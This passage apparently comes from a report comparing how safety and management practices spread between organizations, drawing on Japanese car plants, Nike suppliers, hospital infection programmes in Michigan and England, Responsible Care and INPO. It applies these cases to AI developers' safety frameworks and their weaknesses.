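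The failure rate would depend on the definition of failure. In Florida and Kenney's 1988 survey, 23 percent of the 73 Japanese parts suppliers had no work teams, but 78 percent lacked the full combination of teams, rotation and quality circles. The stricter test is relevant if such practices work best together, as GM's experience suggests.

Following plants over time is more useful. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan, McKenzie and colleagues, 2020) revisits the Indian firms eight or nine years after the experiment. The treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted. The control plants had also dropped many of theirs, and the treated plants were still using a larger share of the 38 practices, by about 20 percentage points. Their labour productivity was an estimated 35 percent higher. The firms were clearly better off, even though a count of lapsed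 practices could suggest failure.

The practices lasted better than the researchers and consultants had predicted in writing. Those that survived best, such as recording defects by type and getting rid of old stock, were closely tied to early, visible gains. Plants tended to drop written procedures, wall displays and anything that needed a manager's daily attention.

Managers' most common reason for dropping a practice was that a new plant manager had arrived. The next was that the firm's directors were short of time, and the third was a belief that the practice did more harm than good. This pattern is worrying for AI safety practices, because many of them need daily attention and guard against disasters that have not happened, so they offer few early gains to keep a new manager interested.

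Florida and Kenney's two surveys also show some practices spreading and others declining. Between 1988 and 1994, the share of Japanese parts suppliers with quality circles rose from 44 to 86 percent, partly because many plants had only just opened at the time of the first survey. The share with self-directed teams, which run much of their own work, fell from 71 to 48 percent. The two samples differ, so some of this change may not be real, but plants seem to have dropped particular practices rather than abandoned the whole set.

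### Lean production and working conditions at Nike's suppliers

A system that improves output does not necessarily make work safer. Nike's suppliers offer a large test of this, because Nike encouraged them to adopt lean production and audited how they treated workers. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business' *How to Improve Working Conditions in the Developing World*, in 2009 Nike began training suppliers' senior managers in waves. Every 12 to 18 months it scored each factory on labour standards, such as wages and hours, and separately on health, safety and the environment.

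*Does Lean Improve Labor Standards?* (Distelhorst, Hainmueller and Locke, 2017) used records from more than 300 clothing factories in 11 developing countries. Its method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in factories that adopted lean production with the change over the same period in factories that did not. In an invented example, noncompliance falls from 40 to 20 percent among adopters and from 40 to 35 percent among the others. The adopters improve by 20 points and the others by 5, so the estimated effect of lean production is a reduction of 15 points.

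Lean production was associated with a 15-percentage-point fall in noncompliance with labour standards, mostly those on pay and working time. According to Harvard's summary of the study, factories recorded hours and paid wages more accurately, were more likely to provide a weekly day off and legally required benefits, and exceeded the limits on working hours less often.

**Health and safety.** The study found no effect on these standards, which cover matters such as emergency exits and the storage of dangerous chemicals.

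Distelhorst and colleagues use this split to work out why lean production helped. If it had simply made managers better organized, health and safety should have improved too. They think lean production more likely changed relations between managers and workers. A factory that has trained its workers to do several jobs and spot defects loses more when they quit. That gives it a reason to pay them properly and let them rest, but no similar reason to clear a fire exit.

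The explanation fits the results, but the study does not prove it. Nike did not assign factories to the programme at random, and managers who were already trying to treat workers better may have been quicker to adopt lean production. Audits may also have detected changes in payroll records more reliably than changes in safety. Still, as at NUMMI, importing a good production system did not result in good safety.

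### Who gets into the sample

Companies that moved their systems abroad chose conditions that made success more likely. Florida and Kenney report that the Japanese car plants put applicants through psychological tests and long interviews, checked their school or work records for absence, and preferred people who had never worked in a factory. Several chose rural sites at least partly to avoid unions, although a larger study of the locations of Japanese car-related plants found no general tendency to avoid unionized areas.

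Choosing suitable workers was a legitimate part of how these companies ran their plants, and Kumon's scale awards points for it. North American plants scored 4.3 out of 5 under "employment policy", largely because they had selected their sites and workers carefully. But this means the results show how the system performs with workers and locations its owner has picked. A company trying to change an old plant, as GM was, can't count on the same results.

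Another difficulty is that 123 of the 196 suppliers Florida and Kenney contacted in 1988 did not reply. Among those that did, 77 percent had work teams, but the share across all 196 could have been anywhere from 29 percent, if none of the others had teams, to 91 percent, if they all did. Neither extreme is likely, but managers who were proud of their Japanese methods may well have been more willing to fill in a questionnaire about them.

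Factories that closed are missing from the data. Only 36 of the suppliers in the 1994 sample had also answered in 1988, and the figures don't show how many of the other 1988 respondents had shut. McKenzie notes that about half of small firms in developing countries disappear within six years, so a researcher who returns after a decade may find only the survivors. The Indian study largely avoided this problem because its firms were large and well established, and the researchers traced every one. But the study randomly assigned only firms that had agreed to let consultants in, and McKenzie admits that the sample was small.

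Most of these biases make transfer look easier than it is. They have less effect on comparisons within a sample, such as the one between cars and electronics, unless a bias was stronger in one group than in the other.

### Companies and countries

Robert Locke's *Managerialism and the Demise of the Big Three* (2009) treats Toyota's Kentucky plant as a successful transfer of Japanese management, though it also presents the argument that such management depends on Japanese culture. Locke cites scholars who trace its cooperative habits to villages that had to flood and work their rice fields together, and to schools where small groups of pupils share responsibility for each other's homework. If lean production depended on such an upbringing, American workers should have struggled with it everywhere, including in Kentucky.

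Companies from the same home country got very different results in the same host country. Their managers' estimates of how much continuous improvement they had reproduced in America ranged from about 30 percent to 100 percent. In North America, Abo's group scored home electronics plants at 2.7 and car parts plants at 3.6, a wider gap than Kumon found between the average scores of car plants on three continents.

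Part of the reason is that there was never a single Japanese system to transfer. *Implementing Different Concepts of Lean Production* (Gough and Fastenau, 2003) points out that continuous improvement meant cheap changes to how people worked at Toyota, but expensive improvements to machinery at Nissan. Suzuki's management was autocratic and so careless about safety that people at one of its Japanese plants repaired robots that were still running. Canadian managers at Suzuki's joint venture with GM had trouble with the habits Suzuki brought from Japan.

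Practices could differ even between plants of the same company. Kumon describes a Japanese carmaker whose American plant had special inspectors check quality, in the American way, while its British plant made ordinary workers responsible for quality, as in Japan.

The host country mattered more for some practices than for others. The clearest case is the wage system, which scored 2.1 in North America and 4.4 in Taiwan, where firms already took seniority and qualifications into account. According to *The Hybridization of the Japanese Production System in the United States* (Itagaki, 1997), the host country's history and society influence what transfers, as do the company's strategic needs and the nature of the practice. On this evidence, knowing the company and the practice it wants to transfer is usually more informative than knowing only the country.

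Ownership may matter most. Most of the factories in these studies belonged at least partly to the company whose system they used, and the Nike suppliers had an important customer urging them to change. In India, practices spread readily between plants with the same owner, but few had spread from one firm to another after eight or nine years. By then, the mix of practices in a firm's other plants closely matched the mix in the plants where the consultants had worked, with a correlation of 0.91.

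## An American hospital safety programme repeated in England

A programme to prevent hospital infections is better evidence than the factory studies, which are mostly about production and few of which could show what would have happened without the new system. The hospital programme was entirely about safety. It began in Michigan in 2003 under the name Keystone, and an English government agency repeated it from 2009 to 2011. The English hospitals joined in stages, so researchers could compare those already taking part with those still waiting.

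Keystone targeted bloodstream infections from central lines. A central line, or central venous catheter, is a narrow tube that a doctor inserts into a large vein, with its tip close to the heart, to give drugs and fluids. It can also let bacteria or fungi into the blood. Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006), in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, put deaths from these infections in American intensive care units at up to 28,000 a year.

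### A nurse who could stop the doctor

Keystone asked staff to follow five practices: washing their hands, cleaning the patient's skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine, using full sterile barriers such as gowns and drapes, avoiding the vein in the groin where possible, and removing lines that patients no longer needed. The federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention already recommended all five.

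Each unit kept the supplies together on a cart and wrote its own checklist around the five practices. A nurse watched the doctor insert the line and stopped the procedure if the doctor skipped a step, except in an emergency. Like Toyota's andon cord, the checklist gave people with less authority the right to halt the work. Some nurses were afraid to use that right, saying they didn't want their "heads bitten off".

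Getting the supplies into hospitals was the easy part of the programme. At the launch, 19 percent of the hospitals included chlorhexidine in their central-line kits. Six weeks after the programme wrote to the hospitals' chief executives, 84 percent had it in stock.

Hospitals measure these infections per 1,000 catheter days, counting one catheter day for each day a patient has a central line. Across 103 units, the mean rate fell from 7.7 before the programme to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. The median fell from 2.7 to zero within three months, so at least half the units then reported no infections.

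The starting figures cover only 55 of the 103 units, mainly because many of the others began the programme immediately and had no "before" period to report. The missing figures probably don't explain the result, because Pronovost and colleagues estimated a fall of 66 percent across all the units and 85 percent in the 53 that reported continuously from the start.

The lack of a control group is more serious. The researchers could not assign the programme at random because all the teams wanted it and wanted to choose when to start. *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) cites later controlled studies which suggest that the effect was probably real. In one, a randomized trial outside Michigan, hospitals using the programme improved faster than the general trend.

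### Six explanations, worked out afterwards

Popular accounts credited the programme's success to a simple checklist. In *Explaining Michigan*, Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues (2011), a team of three social scientists and two of the programme's leaders, call this a myth. They propose six social mechanisms to explain why staff followed the checklist.

One was pressure to join. Forty units answered the first invitation, and others asked to take part as word spread. By the time the programme covered 85 percent of the state's intensive care beds, a hospital that stayed out would have looked bad.

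The people who joined became a community and came to care what people in other units thought of them. In the first weeks, hundreds dialled in to weekly coaching calls. Every six months, up to 500 of them met at residential workshops, where they increasingly ran the sessions themselves and traded advice on dealing with colleagues who refused to cooperate.

The programme also changed how staff saw the infections, which many had regarded as a normal part of treating very sick people. Its leaders told the story of Josie King, an 18-month-old girl who died after a series of hospital errors that began with a catheter infection. They also showed how much infection rates varied between units, which implied that units with high rates could lower them.

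The cart and the checklist had social effects as well as practical ones. A stocked cart showed that the hospital would spend money to prevent infections. The checklist made it normal for nurses to correct doctors, especially where senior doctors asked nurses to challenge them in front of others.

Infection figures put more pressure on the units. Each hospital could compare its own rate with anonymous figures for the whole group, and many units posted their rates on staff notice boards.

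Finally, the programme had what the team calls "hard edges". If a unit failed to send its data, the leaders contacted the hospital's chief executive, and if the data still didn't come they asked the unit to withdraw, though no unit withdrew. The leaders also invited nurses to phone them if a doctor carried on regardless. No nurse ever called for that reason, but some used the threat of a call very effectively. A few doctors called to complain that the programme was fomenting revolution among nurses.

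Much of this was missing from the written protocol because the leaders had improvised it. A hospital working from the protocol alone could have reproduced the checklist and little else. *Explaining Michigan* calls this danger "cargo cult quality improvement", after the physicist Richard Feynman's story of islanders who built imitation runways and waited for planes to land.

The six mechanisms are plausible, but nobody has tested them separately. No researcher observed the units at the time, and two of the five people who developed the theory had run the programme. Szulanski's causal ambiguity applies here, as it did to Toyota, because even the people who had made the programme succeed had to work out afterwards why it had.

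### The staggered start

The English programme, Matching Michigan, ran from April 2009 to March 2011 under the National Patient Safety Agency. Over 200 intensive care units, nearly all of those in England, joined in four successive groups.

When groups join at different times, comparing them can help show whether the programme caused an improvement. In a hypothetical example, groups A and B both have four infections per 1,000 catheter days in January, when group A joins. By June, when group B joins, group A's rate has fallen to three. If group B's rate is still four, the programme probably helped group A. If group B's rate has also fallen to three, something else may have caused both falls.

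The English results looked like the second case. The first group of adult units started at 3.7 infections per 1,000 catheter days, and by the end the rate for all adult units was 1.48, which was 60 percent lower and close to Michigan's 1.4. But each new group started at about the rate the previous group had reached after training. Infections that patients caught outside intensive care, which the programme didn't target, fell just as fast.

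Infections fell just as fast in the units still waiting to start the programme, so it had no clear added effect. Patients were still much safer at the end, and an evaluation designed like Keystone's, comparing only the rates before and after, would have reported a success.

The comparison with waiting units is more informative, but it can't show that the programme had no effect. Those units knew about Keystone and could have used its methods, so they may have improved partly because the programme was coming. This explanation is weaker for infections outside intensive care, though wards in the same hospital may have been under the same pressures.

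The English result also raises the possibility that some of Michigan's improvement came from a decline already under way. *Explaining Matching Michigan* notes that these infections had been falling steeply since 1990, and Keystone had no waiting group for comparison.

### What counts as an infection

All these comparisons depend on hospitals counting infections in the same way. Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2012) spent about 855 hours in 17 English units and found that the units counted them differently, even though the programme had given them all the same definitions.

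*What counts?* (Dixon-Woods, 2013) explains that there were two definitions of infection. A "catheter-associated" infection required one positive sample and a doctor's judgement that the catheter was the source. A "catheter-related" infection required two blood samples, one from the catheter and one from elsewhere in the body, that both grew the same microbe. Many English laboratories weren't equipped for the stricter test, so most reported infections depended on a doctor's judgement.

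Doctors also differed in how readily they sent samples to the laboratory, and units that test less will find fewer infections. In *Variations in catheter-related bloodstream infections rates based on local practices*, a study of three Belgian units, the unit with the lowest rate, 1.13, had also taken fewer samples. Removing one clinical criterion from the definition of infection would have cut that unit's rate by 45 percent but left another unit's rate unchanged at 1.26, so two nearly equal rates would have differed by a factor of two.

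English units also disagreed about which patients to include. Some left out people who had a line for only a few hours after heart surgery, because their risk was low. A unit with three infections in 2,000 catheter days has a rate of 1.5 per 1,000. If it excludes 500 low-risk, infection-free days, its rate rises to 2.0 with no change in care. Other units left out unusual patients, such as those with several lines after complex surgery, and this could have lowered their rates.

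The researchers found that gaming, meaning staff manipulating the figures to look good, played little or no role in the variation, which they called "largely artless rather than artful". Staff were making honest decisions about different evidence, using three systems for collecting data.

Observers could have missed some deliberate cheating, but the ordinary differences were large enough to explain the variation without it. The organizers had also promised to use the data only for learning, which gave the units less reason to cheat, so the finding may not hold where money or jobs depend on the numbers. The Health Foundation, the charity that paid for the research, advises policymakers in its report *Lining Up* (2013) to be cautious about attaching rewards and penalties to such figures.

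The near-match between 1.48 and 1.4 means little because infection-control staff from outside the unit reported the infections in Michigan, while in England the unit's own doctors typically decided what counted as an infection. The decline within England is more reliable, provided that each unit counted infections in roughly the same way throughout. According to *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England*, a programme began in 2011 to create a standardized national system for tracking infections.

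### Inside the English units

Dixon-Woods and colleagues also studied why the programme had made so little visible difference. They observed 19 adult units, including two that had not joined the programme, for about 910 hours and interviewed 98 staff. A related paper, *A qualitative study of speaking out about patient safety concerns*, reports that the interviewees included 34 consultants (senior hospital doctors) and 28 senior nurses, but only 14 junior doctors and eight staff nurses. The interviews therefore provide less evidence about the people expected to challenge their superiors under a safety rule.

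The researchers sorted the 17 participating units by how much their staff credited the programme:

| Response | Units | What staff said |
|---|---|---|
| Transformed | 1 | The programme had radically improved care |
| Boosted | 5 | It had strengthened good practice that already existed |
| Low impact | 11 | It had little influence on what they did |

A low-impact unit could still be safe. Staff in all 19 units, including the two outside the programme, knew the recommended practices and widely used them. Hand washing was consistently good, and staff routinely used chlorhexidine. Some of the low-impact units followed the practices closely but credited earlier efforts.

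The measures meant to support those practices had spread much less. Only eight of the 17 units understood that staff should go through the checklist during the insertion, rather than fill it in afterwards for an audit, and only two always went through it during the insertion. Three handed out the survey meant to start a discussion about safety, and three displayed their infection rates where staff could see them. Eleven struggled to involve a hospital executive, and one unit's safety team met only by email.

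The split between implementation and internalization is clearer here than in any of the factory studies. The checklist's technical content was in use almost everywhere, but the commitment that Keystone had built around it was rare. Even the checklist lost part of its purpose when doctors completed it after the procedure, because nurses then had no chance to intervene. One junior doctor described inserting lines "with just a pair of gloves" because the consultant in charge did it that way and would allow nothing else.

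But the practices had reached these units without a community like Keystone's. Years of pressure from government policy may have done what pressure from colleagues did in Michigan. If so, the weak response to Matching Michigan was more a failure to transfer the programme than the safety practices.

### Why Michigan's enthusiasm didn't travel

Most English staff thought they had already solved the problem. The Department of Health had made nearly the same practices official policy in 2007, two years before the programme began. One consultant said the only difference was basically "wearing a hat". In another unit, someone crossed out "Matching Michigan" on a file and wrote "Exceeding Michigan". Managers at Cadillac had reacted similarly to NUMMI's methods.

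Some of these units were right and had little left to improve. Others had never counted their infections carefully enough to know. A member of the programme team recalled people insisting that England already matched Michigan, then admitting they didn't know their own infection rates.

The agency sponsoring the programme was another obstacle. Staff had lived through years of compulsory reporting and infection targets, which many regarded as harsh, and some expected the agency to use their data to shame them. They remained suspicious even though two respected intensive care clinicians, a doctor and a nurse, helped lead the programme. *Optimising the community-based approach to healthcare improvement* describes how two clinicians also led Keystone, but their host was the state's hospital association. Some English executives confirmed the suspicion by showing interest only in whether the data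 had arrived. A senior nurse said her unit went back to "just tick boxing", a form of ceremonial adoption.

Government backing also helped leaders in the boosted units, who cited the national programme when they asked for money or told reluctant colleagues that good practice was now compulsory. One nurse called the programme "merely a hook" for changes her team already wanted. The outside mandate seems to have helped people who were already committed to the changes, while irritating others.

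The two programmes also differed in how they brought people together:

| | Keystone | Matching Michigan |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Six weeks of weekly conference calls | Training in data collection |
| Meetings | Every six months, staying overnight | Two training events of a day or less |
| Later contact | Regular calls throughout | Conference calls dropped after poor attendance; online seminars continued, with few attending |

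After the training, people from different English units didn't meet again. Most staff believed that their own unit's practice was normal, and they had no colleagues elsewhere to tell them otherwise. In Michigan, by contrast, participants had learned from each other what good practice looked like and felt some shame at falling behind.

These contrasts depend on the theory of how Keystone worked, which may be wrong. The researchers also saw the English units only at particular points in time and did not systematically audit each unit's practices. One of the researchers, Julian Bion, was the programme's senior clinical lead, but he had no access to the field data while the programme was running, and the findings are not favourable to it.

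Dixon-Woods and colleagues think agreement among a unit's senior doctors and nurses was perhaps the most important influence. In some units one consultant championed the programme and the others ignored it. The nurses then had little authority to correct a junior doctor, who could point to the consultants who didn't follow it.

In the transformed unit, earlier attempts at improvement had failed, and staff were shocked by how high their infection rate was. A young consultant built a team of doctors and nurses. He chose senior nurses as the first observers because they would be more confident about interrupting. They watched the consultants as well as the juniors. The unit reported that its infection rate fell to zero, though the researchers could not verify this.

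The shock alone can't explain the change, just as fear of unemployment can't fully explain NUMMI. Other English units also found high rates, but their staff dismissed the figures as bad data and carried on as before.

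## Where the comparison with AI developers holds and where it fails

The evidence from factories and hospitals suggests an argument about AI safety frameworks:

1. A safety practice works well only when other practices support it.
2. The supporting practices are costly and hard for outsiders to see.
3. Organizations that take up the practice therefore copy mainly the visible part.
4. The copy therefore works less well than the original.

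Much of a safety framework depends on support, and decisions, such as when to halt, depend on it more than tools do. A capability threshold is useless without tests that can detect when a model has crossed it, and a bad result changes nothing if nobody has the authority to hold back the release. But some safeguards need little support. A filter can block questions about making nerve agents whatever the staff think of it, just as chlorhexidine cleaned patients' skin in English hospitals where staff thought little of the programme.

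The supporting practices are certainly costly, since they require biologists to design the tests, time to draw out a model's full ability, and managers who will accept a delay. They are also partly hidden, because a published framework doesn't show how hard the testers tried or who overruled whom in the week before a launch. More openness would help only up to a point. GM could inspect anything it liked at NUMMI and still missed much of what mattered.

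A company that has only a rival's safety framework to work from will probably copy what is written there. It is hard to check whether the copy works less well than the original, because nobody knows how well the original works. Researchers could compare hours of labour per car at the NUMMI and Takaoka plants, but they have no similar measure for safety frameworks. A weak copy may also be better than no framework, unless it reassures customers and regulators so much that they stop checking the company's safety practices.

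### Disasters too rare to count

A carmaker discovers a badly fitted part within hours. But the disasters that safety frameworks address may never happen, so an AI developer can't tell from its own record whether its framework works.

A few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose each company has the same chance, *p*, of causing a catastrophe in any year, independently of the others. The chance of getting through *n* company-years without one is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If that chance is below 5 percent for a given *p*, a clean record is good evidence that the true risk is lower than *p*. Now suppose, generously, that all twelve companies with frameworks had followed them for two full years without a catastrophe, a total of 24 company-years. Setting (1 − *p*)<sup>24</sup> equal to 0.05 gives a *p* of about 12 percent, so even that record would be compatible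 with a yearly risk of up to about 12 percent per company.

The nuclear industry once had a much longer clean record. Wallace (2011), in *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*, counts 400 reactor-years without a major event before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. By the same calculation, that record is compatible with a risk as high as about 0.75 percent per reactor each year. At that rate, the 104 American reactors operating in 2011 would have averaged nearly eight major accidents a decade.

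Toyota could show doubters a working factory and its productivity figures, yet GM's leaders still dismissed the figures for years. A researcher trying to persuade a lab to delay a launch has no comparable evidence, since nobody has demonstrated that any lab's framework prevented a catastrophe.

Because disasters are rare, nuclear companies count smaller events that could lead to one. American nuclear companies inspect each other through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), Place, an INPO executive, says the institute aims to halve these smaller events over ten years and that the industry has beaten its target every year. An AI developer could count how often testers get past its filters, and would have results in days.

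But frequent events can be a poor guide to rare ones. The oil company BP reported that its injury and spill rates had fallen by about 75 percent since 1999. In the same period, an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people, and in 2010 its Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. *Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, 2011) cites investigators who found that BP had measured and rewarded personal safety, such as avoiding slips and sprains, while neglecting the equipment and procedures that prevent explosions. A developer could make the same mistake if it tracked everyday misuse of its chatbot and took a falling rate as evidence that its models couldn't help anyone build a weapon.

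### Responsible Care

Lean production usually pays for itself, whereas holding back a model costs revenue and may send customers to a rival. Toyota could also appoint NUMMI's managers, but no AI lab can appoint a rival's, so practices have to spread between labs by imitation, agreement or law. The American chemical industry tried agreement, and its experience is relevant to both differences.

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the chemical industry's reputation. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association made a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care a condition of membership. Its six codes contained over 100 management practices. They required companies to pursue "ongoing reduction" of waste, for example, but let each company choose how much. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and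 its chief executive signed the result. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never expelled one for falling short.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox compared members with non-members, using government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 chemical plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and type of product. They counted a plant as dirty if it emitted more than predicted, even if it emitted less in total than a bigger plant.

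Companies that polluted more than comparable companies were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members improved no faster than before, while other companies began improving faster. In the main analysis, members' relative performance improved more slowly than non-members'. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but few companies joined or left, so this analysis had little data for detecting a difference. King and Lenox conclude only that the programme had no visible benefit for members' pollution.

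Membership in an industry code may work as a "smoke screen". If every company signs the same code, outsiders find it harder to identify those with poor records, so those companies gain the most from signing. The same could happen with AI safety frameworks, though we can't tell from the chemical industry data whether it has.

One concern about this study is that members may have been unusual before they joined. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to separate the effect of membership from the reasons for joining by using conditions at a company's other plants. For example, pressure on a plant in New Jersey may give its owner a reason to join, but it doesn't directly reduce pollution at the owner's plant in Louisiana. Across 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, members' plants again cut pollution no more than comparable plants. In several versions of the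 analysis, members' toxic air pollution relative to plant size was 7 to 9 percent higher than it would have been without membership.

The results for accidents were different. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership reduced serious accidents by 69 percent, or about three a year for every 100 plants. Members' plants had more accidents than other plants, and the estimated reduction appears only after correcting for the kinds of company that joined. A second method, which matched similar plants, gave a reduction about a fifth as large, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

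The same researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, explain the contrast in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* They say that preventing accidents saves a company money on liability and insurance and depends largely on managers paying attention, while cutting pollution often takes expensive new equipment and brings little return. The companies had promised to do both, but seem to have kept only the promise that was profitable.

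AI frameworks also combine the two kinds of promise. A developer that sells access to its model has its own reasons to protect the weights from theft, but it has much less to gain commercially from halting a project.

King and Lenox hoped that outside auditors would make the programme work better. The association made third-party certification mandatory in 2005. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no statistically significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. Serious accidents are rare enough that the study could have missed a modest benefit, but certification evidently did not solve the problem.

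Responsible Care may have helped the industry in another way. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others after the industry set up the scheme. This is good for the public only if the industry had become safer, and a trade association can protect its members by improving their image without making them safer.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

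American nuclear companies founded INPO nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Although the companies paid for it and their chief executives sat on its board, the industry gave it the authority to press individual members to change. A description published by the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls this arrangement unique.

By 2011 the institute was inspecting each site about every two years. A team of around 20 people spent two weeks at the plant and several more on preparation and review. About a third of them were permanent inspectors. The rest came on loan from the industry, some for up to two years and others for a single inspection, and the latter could not work for the company under review. The team watched operators handle simulated emergencies and examined maintenance, training and safety culture. The institute avoided checklists in its reports because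 it didn't want plants to tick boxes.

Each site then received a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year the institute's president gathered the chief executives in a private room and showed them everyone's grades. An executive whose plant scored 4 had to explain it on the spot, and a 5 meant problems serious enough to trigger a shutdown. The industry's mutual insurer also saw the grades and charged poor performers higher premiums.

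| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO around 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Who assessed members | The members themselves | Visiting teams, partly from other companies |
| What other chief executives saw | Progress discussed at meetings | Every site's grade |
| Penalties | Expulsion, never used for poor performance | Higher premiums, possible loss of insurance, word to the regulator |
| Who took part | About 160 of roughly 1,500 chemical firms | All 26 companies running nuclear plants |

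INPO's power became clear at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984 its inspectors reported serious safety problems there, including staff asleep on duty. The company's response didn't satisfy INPO, which sent more inspectors and sterner letters. The NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then convened a panel of industry figures that condemned the company's restart plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. *Changing Business as Usual* treats this as the moment when the industry learned that it had to take INPO seriously.

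Performance improved a great deal. According to Wallace, a former nuclear executive, a typical plant in the 1980s produced 63 percent of its maximum possible output and had seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2011 it produced 91 percent and normally had none. Workers' radiation exposure had fallen by five-sixths.

These figures don't show how much of the improvement was due to INPO. The NRC was inspecting the same plants, and plant owners had a strong interest in producing more electricity. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that when nearly every company in an industry joins a scheme at once, researchers have no outsiders to compare them with. So the evidence that Responsible Care didn't reduce pollution is better than the evidence that INPO succeeded. King and Lenox treat the need for sanctions as a hypothesis, and the comparison between the two schemes is consistent with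 that hypothesis but doesn't prove it.

INPO also had advantages that AI developers lack. Regulation limited competition between nuclear companies, so a company seldom lost customers by sharing a safety lesson. The companies ran a small number of known reactor designs at fixed sites. Safety and profit also often coincided. Recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million, according to Place in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026).

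The oil spill commission faced the same difficulty when it considered an INPO for offshore drilling. ExxonMobil's chief executive told it that "safety is not proprietary", but a senior regulator warned that inspectors from rival companies might see confidential technology. Oil companies also wanted assurance that cooperating on safety wouldn't expose them to antitrust claims. AI developers resemble oil companies more than nuclear utilities in these respects, and an agreement between rivals to delay their products would draw especially close scrutiny from competition authorities.

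Even in the nuclear industry, several startups, many of them founded by technology entrepreneurs, have hesitated to join INPO. Camacho reports that only one of the nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors belonged to INPO's scheme for suppliers. A former NRC official said that such businesses question anything that doesn't directly help them make money. An adviser to one startup said it was too early to commit, partly because INPO's methods were designed around larger reactors.

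Some of the startups' hesitation to join INPO is only a matter of timing, since many of them have designs but no plant to inspect. INPO had confidentiality agreements with seven other companies and expected more to join, and insurers may eventually push them to. But the startups also know the lesson of Three Mile Island, so their hesitation suggests that the established companies' cooperation depended on their circumstances as well as on that lesson.

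### What AI developers already share

In some ways, practices should transfer more easily between AI labs than between car companies, because researchers move between labs and publish much of their work. A lab can also copy another's test software exactly, whereas GM could not reproduce NUMMI by photographing it. The lab would still have to learn how to draw out a model's full ability.

Staff who move between organizations can bring knowledge that documents leave out. INPO relies on this. It has about 60 people on loan alongside its 300 employees, and its visiting inspectors take ideas back to their own plants. But a lab that hires a rival's head of safety testing and gives her no say over releases repeats the mistake GM made when it used the first managers who returned from NUMMI only as advisers.

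Mobility also has a drawback, because a lab that pauses a project may lose researchers who disagree with the pause, and they can continue similar work at a rival. Toyota didn't have to worry that workers who disliked stopping the line would leave and build the same car for a competitor.

### The argument over safety culture

Researchers call an organization "high-reliability" if it runs dangerous, complicated operations with very few serious accidents. Nuclear plants and aircraft carriers are the usual examples. Writers on AI safety disagree about how much AI companies can learn from them.

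Much of the academic work is hopeful. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review, says that researchers who draw on nuclear safety regulation are quite optimistic that AI can build on proven methods. It also lists difficulties, including that AI models are opaque and that what "safe" means for them may be ambiguous.

In *Safety culture for AI is important*, Manheim is more worried about how people behave once they have the methods. He argues that audits are most useful when an organization already prioritizes safety, and he expects safety measures to turn into box-ticking without people who care. He wants developers to build a safety culture by anticipating risks, attacking their own systems to find weaknesses, and using audits. Even an audit of a careless company would have some value, because everyone would then know that the company was careless.

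Manheim admits that this will be hard. Safety cultures usually grow around routines such as checklists and drills, which suit dangers that people face every day, but most of AI's worst risks lie in the future and would fall largely on people outside the company. Developers also disagree about what the risks are. They have inherited habits from universities, where few researchers worry about the consequences of their work, and from startups, which prize speed.

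A commenter on Manheim's post objects that industries adopt a safety culture only after a loss, usually of life, and that the two worst reactor accidents, Chernobyl and Fukushima, came after the reforms that followed Three Mile Island. The point about timing is a fair warning, although the commenter could find no deaths from Three Mile Island, so a frightening accident can be enough to prompt reform. The later accidents are weaker evidence against safety culture because they happened in the Soviet Union and Japan, while the reforms centred on American plants. They do show that one country can reform its industry while the rest of the world remains at risk.

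A further difficulty for Manheim is that culture is hard to measure, and a favourable overall assessment can hide a serious warning. Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon rig, commissioned a survey of its safety culture that reached the rig in March 2010. The reviewers judged the rig "relatively strong" in many core aspects of safety management, although 46 percent of the crew members surveyed thought that some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. About five weeks later, the rig exploded, killing 11 people.

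Sceptics of high-reliability methods argue that a nuclear plant repeats a known operation, while an AI lab keeps building things that nobody has built before. Rules written for familiar hazards may not fit, and people who learn to work around rules they find pointless may then work around useful ones too. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) also warns of "superficial adherence to predetermined safety procedures", though it describes nuclear power as the closest parallel to advanced AI and argues that liability law should reward companies for engaging with new risks.

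Some of these sceptics would rather learn from makers of computer chips and self-driving cars, who develop new products in which a mistake could cost billions. Such companies often have a separate team, sometimes larger than the design team, that looks for faults before release. These industries are a better match for the pace of AI development. But a chip's testers have a specification of what the chip should do, and nobody has an equally clear one for a safe AI model.

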